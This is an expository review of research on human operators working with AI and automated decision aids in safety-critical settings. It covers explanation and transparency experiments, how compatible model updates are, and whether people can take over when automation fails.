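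Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, give the example of an autonomous machine that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Its display showed its current resources at level 1, its priorities at level 2 and the effect on its future resources at level 3. But researchers apply the levels inconsistently, so "high transparency" can mean quite different things in different experiments. The model also has no obvious place for known weaknesses.

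### Explaining only what the operator is missing

The SAT model sorts information by type, but it doesn't settle how much of it a particular operator needs. Sreedharan and colleagues approach this through model reconciliation, which treats an explanation as a correction to the operator's mental model. The machine compares its own picture of the task with its estimate of hers, and looks for the smallest set of corrections, E, that makes its plan the sensible choice from her point of view:

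machine's plan = best plan in (operator's model + E)

Take the air traffic controller from the first section, whose aid proposes sending aircraft B in front of A. Suppose she thinks that turning B behind A would add 4 miles and sending it in front would add 7. The aid's calculation also includes a third aircraft behind A, which would force B into a much wider turn, and wind that is stronger than she thinks, which adds the equivalent of a mile to either option.

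| What the aid tells her | Cost of turning B behind A | Cost of sending B in front | Better option in her picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | Behind |
| The wind | 5 | 8 | Behind |
| The third aircraft | 10 | 7 | In front |
| Both | 11 | 8 | In front |

The aid should therefore mention the third aircraft and leave out the wind. The aid's calculation included the wind, but it makes no difference to the choice.

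This is an attractive idea for operators with little time to read. It relies on a good estimate of what the operator already believes, though, and it treats the machine's picture as the correct one. If the third aircraft is a false radar echo, a successful explanation will bring the controller round to the machine's mistake. At least she can look for the aircraft on her own screen, which she couldn't do with a vague message about "overall efficiency". Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. (Language models can write out reasons in ordinary words, but a later section considers whether people can rely on them.)

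### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An explanation can affect the operator's understanding, her trust, her agreement with the machine and the correctness of her decisions, and any of these can change without the others. Understanding means she knows what the machine is doing and can anticipate when it will err. Trust is how far she believes she can rely on it, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often she follows its advice. Her decisions are correct when she accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice.

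Agreement and correctness are the hardest to distinguish. Suppose an aid gives right advice in 80 cases out of 100 and wrong advice in 20. An officer accepts 70 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions. After the designers add an explanation, she accepts 76 right recommendations and 13 wrong ones. She now makes 83 correct decisions, but she also follows three more pieces of bad advice. If one of them causes a collision, the explanation has done more harm than good.

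### The record up to 2021

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work that met their criteria. The results were mostly encouraging. In six of them, people responded to a machine's proposals. Three of these six found that people made better decisions with more transparency, one found no effect, and none found a change in workload. Transparency also tended to help people who supervised a machine and could step in. The evidence was unclear for people who only monitored the machine, partly because they had so little to do that there was hardly any performance to measure.

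The most realistic evidence in the review comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported that the task was less demanding. In the third, the automation started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activity. These displays gave no clear benefit, and operators became worse at noticing deviations and checking information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the automation.

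Skraaning and Jamieson's participants were unusual in being experts. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the task, often students. Only four used experts, and two of those counted car drivers as experts.

### When the advice is wrong

Tatasciore and colleagues had students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. A program recommended one after weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and it was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the program gave each factor. The detailed display added graphs of how the program had scored the vehicles, including any allowance for conditions such as rain. Students could in principle use these graphs to spot errors, because the rain symbol was missing if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route.

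The researchers pooled six of their experiments with this task. With the detailed display, people accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, trusted the program more and found the work easier. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the program whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy improved because most of the advice was correct.

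Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people would study the details more carefully if they had chosen to see them. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose either display for each mission. They chose the detailed one only 39% and 43% of the time, although it appeared at once and caused little clutter. In the first experiment they sensibly chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. The detailed display had no clear effect on overall accuracy in these experiments even when everyone had to use it, so the results aren't decisive evidence against giving people a choice.

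*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between trust and performance. It analysed results from 126 people who steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. After five moves, an aid that was right 87% of the time highlighted the most likely suspect. Half the participants also saw a one-line reason, such as that a ship had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

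People who saw the aid's reasons trusted it more (5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.03), but they were no more accurate. When the aid was wrong, participants followed it 71% of the time. Those who saw reasons followed it more often than those who didn't (74% compared with 68%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that explanations changed how often people followed wrong advice.

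The participants seem to have read the explanation, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. But it gave them little new information, because people who picked the right ship could identify its behaviour 93% of the time with or without it. It was also a poor guide to the aid's errors, because the aid chose its suspect by counting suspicious moves and the explanation reported that count. If an innocent ship happened to move suspiciously, the count that misled the aid would also be shown to the participant as evidence against the ship.

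### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran a much larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

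*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages express the change in a nurse's concern as a share of the gap between unaided ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients. If that gap was 4 points, for example, doing 100% worse on an emergency patient would mean rating concern 4 points lower, at about the usual level for a patient who wasn't in danger.

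Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) as an indicator that "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had effects similar to those of predictions, but weaker.

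The experiment deliberately tested the extremes, so its figures don't show how often an AI would mislead nurses on a real ward. Almost all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting a bad prediction. But the algorithm did badly on some cases that participants handled easily by themselves. In those cases, its predictions led them away from correct judgements, and the explanation didn't prevent this.

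Explanations can also be wrong. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. Novices are probably the least able to recognise a plausible but false explanation, so the result may not extend to specialists.

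### Telling operators in advance

Some information about a machine is more useful to operators before the work begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with a simulated collision-avoidance aid. Participants learned a simplified rule of the sea: turn right to pass behind a ship approaching from the right. Sometimes turning left was safer, but people in an earlier study had often refused advice to do so. The researchers therefore added the rule to the aid's calculation, alongside safety and efficiency, and told 72 students about all three factors before the task began.

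The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study. This makes sense, because someone who knows that the aid's advice takes the rule into account can see a left turn as a deliberate exception rather than an oversight. Explanations should also make people less likely to follow wrong advice, and although they rarely do, the students followed it less often than the earlier participants (68%, compared with 85%).

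The evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares two separate experiments, and both the instructions and the aid's calculation changed between them. Either change could have made the difference. The paper also gives the earlier compliance rate for left turns as 63% in one place and 48% in another. These figures may cover different sets of trials, but if the earlier rate was 63%, compliance did not improve. The paper's discussion sections are also inconsistent about whether the ships passed at a safer distance.

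In a second experiment, 56 students used a similar aid, and half of them also saw a confidence figure for each recommendation. The figures made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Participants who saw them followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The way the researchers set the figures may help explain the result.

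| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence the aid displayed | How often the aid was right | How often participants complied (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The aid's accuracy varied by about 40 percentage points, but its displayed confidence varied by no more than 15. A participant who saw 67% on one problem and 76% on the next had little reason to treat them differently, although the aid was far more reliable on the second. Participants also saw a score after each problem, and both groups complied less on the harder ones, so they had probably learned from experience when the aid was less reliable, which the confidence figures were meant to show. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that displaying confidence was ineffective. That is true of this display, but a better-calibrated one could still help,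 especially where operators get less feedback.

Knowing an AI's specific weaknesses may help an operator more than a general confidence figure because it directs her attention to particular cases. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that people performed better with an explanation of where the AI was weak. In dynamic control, the situation keeps changing while the operator acts, so she can't check everything. Knowing where the machine tends to fail helps her decide what to check.

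*Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested similar disclosures in a classification task. People were right 82.5% of the time when the AI helper explained its confidence and 81.5% when it assessed its own likely errors, compared with 78% for people with no helper. The people with no helper lacked both the AI's help and its disclosures, so this comparison can't show how much the disclosures contributed. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, which is another reason to measure decisions rather than rely on such ratings.

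### Why do the results conflict?

An explanation can expose a machine's mistake only if it looks different when the machine is wrong and the operator has something to compare it with. The one-line reasons in the hostile-ship experiment looked much the same whether the aid was right or wrong. The graphs in the vehicle experiments showed errors, but people had to compare them with a map to notice that a symbol was missing. MAHALO's fuller explanations seem to have helped controllers see where an aid's target separation differed from their own.

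*The aid's reliability* affects both how people behave and how researchers should judge the result. When an aid is right 80% or 90% of the time, most checks merely confirm its advice, so people have little incentive to continue. Agreeing with the aid more often can even improve accuracy. In the hostile-ship experiment, people with the aid identified 75% of cases correctly, but they would have reached 87% by always following it. If researchers report only average accuracy, explanations that make people more compliant will therefore tend to look better, even when they make people worse at catching errors. Researchers also have few mistakes to study when an aid is reliable. The first collision-avoidance experiment had only four wrong recommendations per person.

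Greater *task difficulty* gives the operator more reason to want an explanation but leaves her less attention for reading it. Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six moving ships may have left their participants too little memory to use the explanations. Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that practice also matters. In their second experiment, the detailed display improved accuracy among people who used it in the last of three blocks but not among those who used it in the first. Short experiments with novices may therefore underestimate how much a trained operator could gain from the same display.

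Time pressure limits how often people look at explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts said that explanations were useful, but mostly in retrospect. They seldom asked for one during the task, mainly because they felt short of time. When they did, it was usually because the machine disagreed with their own first decision. Model reconciliation is designed for this situation, and the finding suggests that briefly explaining the disagreement would be more useful than explaining all of the machine's reasoning.

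*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that people respond best to selective, well-timed explanations, and that constant or very detailed ones can get in the way. It suggests giving explanations when the machine's confidence is low, the situation is complex or the action is risky. Low confidence shouldn't be the only trigger, since a machine can be confidently wrong. Operators should also be able to ask for an explanation at any time. Designers should test explanations on cases where the machine is wrong, and measure separately how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

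## What happens to an operator's understanding when the machine changes?

Knowing where a machine tends to fail helps an operator only while the machine keeps failing in the same places. Developers regularly update their systems, usually to make them more accurate, but an update that corrects some errors can introduce others. The operator may then trust the machine in cases where it used to be right and is now wrong.

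*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions about them with the more accurate version. A longer paper by the same group, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), introduced a way to measure this problem.

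### How operators learn when to trust a machine

An operator learns mostly from experience which cases a machine gets right. She follows or rejects its advice, sees what happens and adjusts her mental model. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn this more easily if the machine's errors depend on only a few features and always occur when those features are present.

Even with immediate feedback, people may adjust slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with help from an AI. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change. It was more likely to change when the result was further from what they expected. Some people may have changed their minds too slightly to report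 it, so the figure probably overstates how often they learned nothing.

### Measuring an update's compatibility

An update is *locally compatible* with an operator if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and she trusts the machine. It is *globally compatible* if the new version is right in every case where the old one was. If a doctor always ignores the software's predictions about children, new errors about children would break global compatibility but not local compatibility with her. A developer with thousands of users can't track which predictions each of them trusts, so global compatibility is the more practical goal.

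Few updates achieve it completely, so Bansal and colleagues use a score:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 85, including only 68 of the original 80. The score is 68/80, or 0.85. The update has corrected 17 errors but introduced 12 new ones in cases where the operator had learned to trust the machine.

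The table shows what this could cost her under the payments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. She earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for working out the answer herself.

| Version and strategy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, accepting the 80 cases she trusts | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
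| New version, accepting the same 80 cases | 68 | 12 | $0.80 |
| New version, accepting everything | 85 | 15 | $1.00 |
| New version, after learning exactly where it fails | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

After the update, the operator would do better to accept everything than to rely on what she learned about the old version. Learning the new version perfectly would earn her only 20 cents more per 100 cases than before. If she took 100 cases to learn it, she would need another 1,200 to make up the $2.40 she lost while learning.

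The score counts all cases equally, so it doesn't show how serious the new errors are or whether they are concentrated in one group, such as elderly patients. Developers of safety-critical systems should also calculate the score separately for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What happened when researchers updated the AI

Bansal and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of updates. People hired online sorted 150 box-like objects as defective or not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers set the right answers at random so that nobody could become good at the task itself. Players could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example about blue squares.

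After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, it kept failing on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right.

The compatible update improved players' results. With the incompatible update, they did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn Marvin's errors. Both updates made the error pattern more complex, from two features to three, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

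### Training a more compatible version

Developers usually train a new version to minimise its errors without considering what the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The setting λ determines how much compatibility matters. If λ is 2, an error on a case the old version got right counts three times as much as any other error. The new version can still correct the old one's mistakes. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well.

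To find out how compatible ordinary updates are, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, without the penalty. They did this with two kinds of model and three datasets.

| What the classifier predicted | Score with logistic regression (a simple statistical model) | Score with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict would reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower would fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
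| Whether a patient would die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The new classifiers all ranked people by risk better than the old one, but even the most compatible got about a quarter of the cases the old one had classified correctly wrong. The score of 0.40 needs some caution. If the old classifier had classified 70 of 100 patients correctly, a score of 0.40 would mean that the new one classified at most 58 correctly. Better ranking doesn't guarantee more correct yes-or-no answers, so the low score may partly reflect a change in the level of risk that counted as a "yes". Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most updates.

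When Bansal and colleagues added the penalty and raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance. Further increases reduced performance more. The best compromise between compatibility and performance depends partly on how long the new version will be in service, since operators have more time to benefit from relearning a system that will last five years than one that will last a month.

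*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes other, later methods that combine several models or set a strict limit on new errors during training.

### Updates to language models

In language-model research, a negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is one minus the compatibility score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured this rate for several small open models. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. The compatibility score was therefore 0.71 on this test, compared with 0.97 on a test of simpler maths problems.

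Qwen2.5 got only about 41% of the multiple-choice questions right, and some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses that an operator wouldn't have learned to trust. Flips were also more common where the old model had been less confident. The score therefore probably overstates the loss of reliable answers.

Sheng and Lu also tried using the old model for the 10% of questions most at risk of a flip. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three combinations of model and task they tested. The old model recovered some lost answers but got other questions wrong that the new model would have answered correctly.

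*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well successive versions of commercial and open models graded the relevance of a passage to a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini with the same instructions, accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%. The new model must have misgraded nearly half of the passages that the old one graded correctly. The paper describes this loss as 28% of the old model's correct judgements, but the 28% must be a share of all judgements, because losing 28% of the correct ones would lower accuracy by only 16 points, not 21.

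With more detailed instructions, the same replacement made the grades slightly more accurate. Compatibility therefore depends on how an organisation uses a model, and a general benchmark can't replace a test on the organisation's own work. Some updates are much less disruptive. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only about 5% of correct judgements by the same calculation.

### Changes the operator doesn't know about

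Many organisations use language models that run on the provider's computers. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers retire versions of these models within 12 to 18 months and don't always announce changes to them. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same experiment, run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o, gave opposite results in the two months. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is a reasonable inference, but the evidence comes from only one case.

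Software can also hide that a model is no longer available. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications that had to switch models and found silent failures in 14 of 180 cases. One application that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

People who know they have a new model seem to explore it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that when 246 users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, much like that of new chatbot users. But these users had chosen to switch, and an operator who doesn't know about an update has no reason to explore.

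Some systems keep changing because they learn from new data. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that if two hospitals update the same diagnostic system with their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both could get different diagnoses for identical cases. He calls the underlying problem *update opacity*, meaning that users can't tell why the new version gives a different answer from the old one.

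The effects of frequent small updates can add up. Suppose a system is updated every month, each update has a compatibility score of 0.95, and each makes the system fail on a random 5% of the originally correct cases it still gets right. After a year, only 54% of the originally correct cases would have stayed right throughout. The operator might also see too few cases of each kind to learn what one update changed before the next arrived.

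### Telling operators what changed

Besides trying to prevent new errors, developers can tell operators about them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements about where an AI tends to fail. The doctor in the first example might read that the new version is often wrong about patients over 75.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, 225 participants classified reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and others also saw a warning about the types of case where it did badly. The warnings could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's errors in the cases the warnings covered and relied on it more in the others. They helped less when the errors were already obvious or people couldn't work out the right answer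 themselves. The researchers suggest revising the warnings after each update to the AI, but they did not test this.

Showing the old and new versions side by side can also help. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, then judge whether the updated agent was better. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the two versions in situations where they differed most chose the better one 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw them in the situation where they had given their corrections. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so satisfaction was a poor guide to whether a demonstration worked.

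The researchers used the same scoring rule to choose the most revealing situation and to determine which agent was better. A developer with such a rule could simply reject a harmful update. The method seems more useful for an update that is better overall but worse in some situations, because it could show operators where to be careful.

Explaining every update may not be practical. Bansal and colleagues note that updates can be frequent and change many things at once, and often can't be summarised in terms people understand. Hatherley adds that a general notice about an update won't explain why a particular answer changed, and that too many notices could overload the operator. A more compatible update would at least leave less to explain. A hospital could also run the old and new versions together for a few weeks and show doctors the kinds of patient for which the two versions' answers differ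 most.

### Does this apply to trained professionals?

None of these experiments changed a system that professionals already knew well. Bansal and colleagues designed their game so that players couldn't recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge, but a doctor often can. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues studied volunteers who had experience identifying stalled blood vessels in videos of mouse brains. The most skilled could generally tell when to follow an AI's advice. Whether the advice helped or hurt varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI. Expertise probably protects operators somewhat against an incompatible update, although this study didn't include one.

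But professionals also face difficulties that the game left out. Players saw the result of every decision at once, while the doctor may have to wait a month to find out whether a patient is readmitted. If she puts the patient in a support programme and the patient stays well, she may never know whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked. She may also have years of experience with the old version to unlearn, and too little time to check each answer. Experts would probably make fewer errors at first after an incompatible update, but they might take much longer to discover what had changed.

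A new version of a machine can surprise professionals even when it feels familiar, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. Pilots' experience with the older model still applied in ordinary flight, but it hadn't prepared them for MCAS responding to a faulty sensor. A compatibility test that covered only ordinary flights would have missed this, so developers also need to test how a new version behaves when something fails.

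## How much can be automated if a human must be able to take over?

Automation usually improves routine work and makes it easier, but an operator who has spent months watching a machine do her job may be badly prepared to take over when it fails. She may not know what state the process is in, and she may be out of practice at controlling it by hand. Designers have to plan for both routine operation and failure, and researchers disagree about how much improving performance in one worsens it in the other.

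### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, summarises her argument that automation makes the operator's job more crucial and more difficult, although many engineers expect the opposite. The operator has to take over the cases the machine can't handle, so she gets the hardest ones and the least practice.

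Besides practice, an operator who stops controlling a process by hand loses her mental picture of it. Bainbridge pointed out that people who control a process by hand build this picture from the predictions and decisions they have already made. That takes time, so an operator who responds to an alarm after an hour of other work doesn't have it. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

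Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operator is to be aware of critical information and able to take over. More automation can mean more automated functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of automated tasks. Reliability contributes because people have little reason to watch a machine that almost never fails. The National Academies add that organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else, which draws their attention away from the automated task.

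A more reliable machine can still be safer overall. The table uses invented figures to show when it would be.

| | Failures per 10,000 shifts | Failures the operator recovers from | Accidents per 10,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| New system, operator out of practice | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| New system, operator in practice | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |

The new system fails a tenth as often as the old one, but accidents double if the operator recovers from only 80% of its failures. It is safer only if she recovers from more than 90%. Designers therefore need to know how well operators recover from failures, as well as how often the system fails.

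### What the experiments found

Researchers who study this trade-off usually count one machine as more automated than another if it does more of the work at one stage, covers a later stage or covers more stages. In intensive care, a monitor that flags abnormal readings has a low degree of automation. A system that also diagnoses the patient is more automated, one that recommends treatment is more automated still, and one that gives the drug itself through a pump is the most automated of the four. These criteria don't settle which machine is more automated when one fully automates the diagnosis and another partly automates the choice of treatment.

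The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result. A correlation of 1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

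| Result | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These correlations measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how large the changes were. The meta-analysis also treated every statistically insignificant difference as a tie, so a small experiment that missed a real effect counted as finding none. The evidence on workload was borderline, and two of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found that it improved with more automation.

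The losses seemed to be greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared machines on either side of this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people who have to choose an action themselves keep track of what is going on. If recovery matters, the operator should therefore keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

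This advice is sensible, but the figure of −0.90 supports it only weakly. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. In addition, the boundary came from a search for patterns after the main analysis.

The meta-analysis found no degree of automation low enough to bring benefits without drawbacks, which undermines the common advice to choose a medium level. The National Academies likewise report that operators are more aware at intermediate levels than under full automation, but generally not aware enough to solve the problem.

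### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments tested students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, the automated procedure could not continue, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant losing coolant. With more automation, the crews handled the fault no worse and had better situation awareness, but their workload didn't fall.

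Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the procedure software kept working and may have helped the crews respond. They would have preferred a test in which the software became unavailable or gave wrong instructions. They describe the experiment fairly, but operators also have to step in when a fault elsewhere keeps the automation from doing its job. Skraaning and Jamieson continue the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation events to challenge overly narrow definitions of failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, MCAS followed its specification and the sensor was at fault, but the pilots still had to recover.

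The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But an operator could know that a valve was important without having known, at the critical moment, whether it was open. Operators also gave their ratings after having time to work out what had happened.

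Wickens and colleagues also point out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) by adding two scenarios to the analysis, and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. This makes a large effect less likely, though a small one remains possible. Repetition could also have hidden an effect, because a stuck valve would have been little surprise to crews by the fourth scenario. But Jamieson and Skraaning later reported that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution.

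The two remaining objections are that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off, and that it gave too little weight to the operators' own views. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. This could be because the system was new to them, but experienced operators may also have recognised a risk that didn't appear in a few hours of testing.

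The laboratory experiments mostly show what happens when a machine stops doing a task and someone with little experience has to take over. The nuclear study shows how eight trained crews with written procedures handled a plant fault while software carried out varying amounts of the procedure. A control room designer therefore can't assume that more automation always reduces operators' awareness, but eight crews are too few to rule it out. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real work settings. Neither kind of experiment lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's concern that operators lose their skills over the years.

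Balfe et al. also found, in *Impact of Automation*, that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But a disruption doesn't necessarily require people to take over from the automation, so these results are better evidence about workload than about recovery.

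Levels of automation are also limited as a design tool because a designer who knows that a system is at level six still can't look up how long its operator will take to recover. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning cited a related criticism from 1985, that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed a large body of data on human performance.

### Taking over a car

In a partially automated car, the driver has to watch the road all the time. In a conditionally automated car, she can do something else but must take over when the car signals. To do so, she has to look up, understand the traffic and act. At 108 km/h the car travels 30 metres a second, so a ten-second warning has to come 300 metres before the hazard.

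Drivers may put their hands on the wheel long before they understand the situation, just as the Lion Air crews reacted to a force within seconds but took much longer to identify its cause. Takeover time should therefore include the time a driver needs to choose a suitable response. The average is also a poor basis for the warning time. If most drivers need 5 seconds but one in 20 needs 15, a 10-second warning will be too short for the slower drivers.

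Evidence on how automation affects drivers' attention is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness. But 45% reported more complacency, 21% relying on it too much, and 15% mind-wandering and driving while tired. She suggests that awareness becomes more variable, because drivers have more freedom to look around but sometimes stop paying attention. Both groups of answers could then be true, and a driver's average awareness would hide the moments when they are least ready to take over. Drivers can't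 reliably identify these moments themselves. Endsley also cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's actual situation awareness and how they rated it.

The results of takeover experiments also depend on the kind of failure researchers choose. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving studies and found that many used similar takeover scenarios. Only two used systemic failures, such as a bad sensor reading that causes an error in otherwise working software. These failures matter because a car that doesn't detect its own error won't alert the driver to take over. Studies that give drivers a clear warning don't measure how long they would take to notice the problem without one.

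### Power grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a European research project, studies how people and AI could share control of power grids, railways and air traffic. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes applications they developed with the organisations that run these networks. The project considers AI that assists operators, AI and operators that learn from each other, and autonomous AI under human supervision.

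On a power grid, too much current heats a line until protective equipment disconnects it. Engineers currently use simulations to look for solutions by hand, such as redirecting power or changing how much each power station generates. The project proposes an assistant that recommends such actions and learns from the engineers' responses. Each decision has a *last time to decide*, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. For example, if a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, somebody has to decide within 8 minutes.

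If an autonomous system might hand this problem to an operator, the designers also have to allow for the time she needs to understand it:

latest handover = deadline − time for the action to work − time for the operator to understand and decide

If an operator needs 5 of the 8 minutes available, the system has to call her within the first 3. A system that works on the problem alone for 7 minutes leaves her formally in charge with 1 minute to decide. The same calculation applies to a car, but in seconds.

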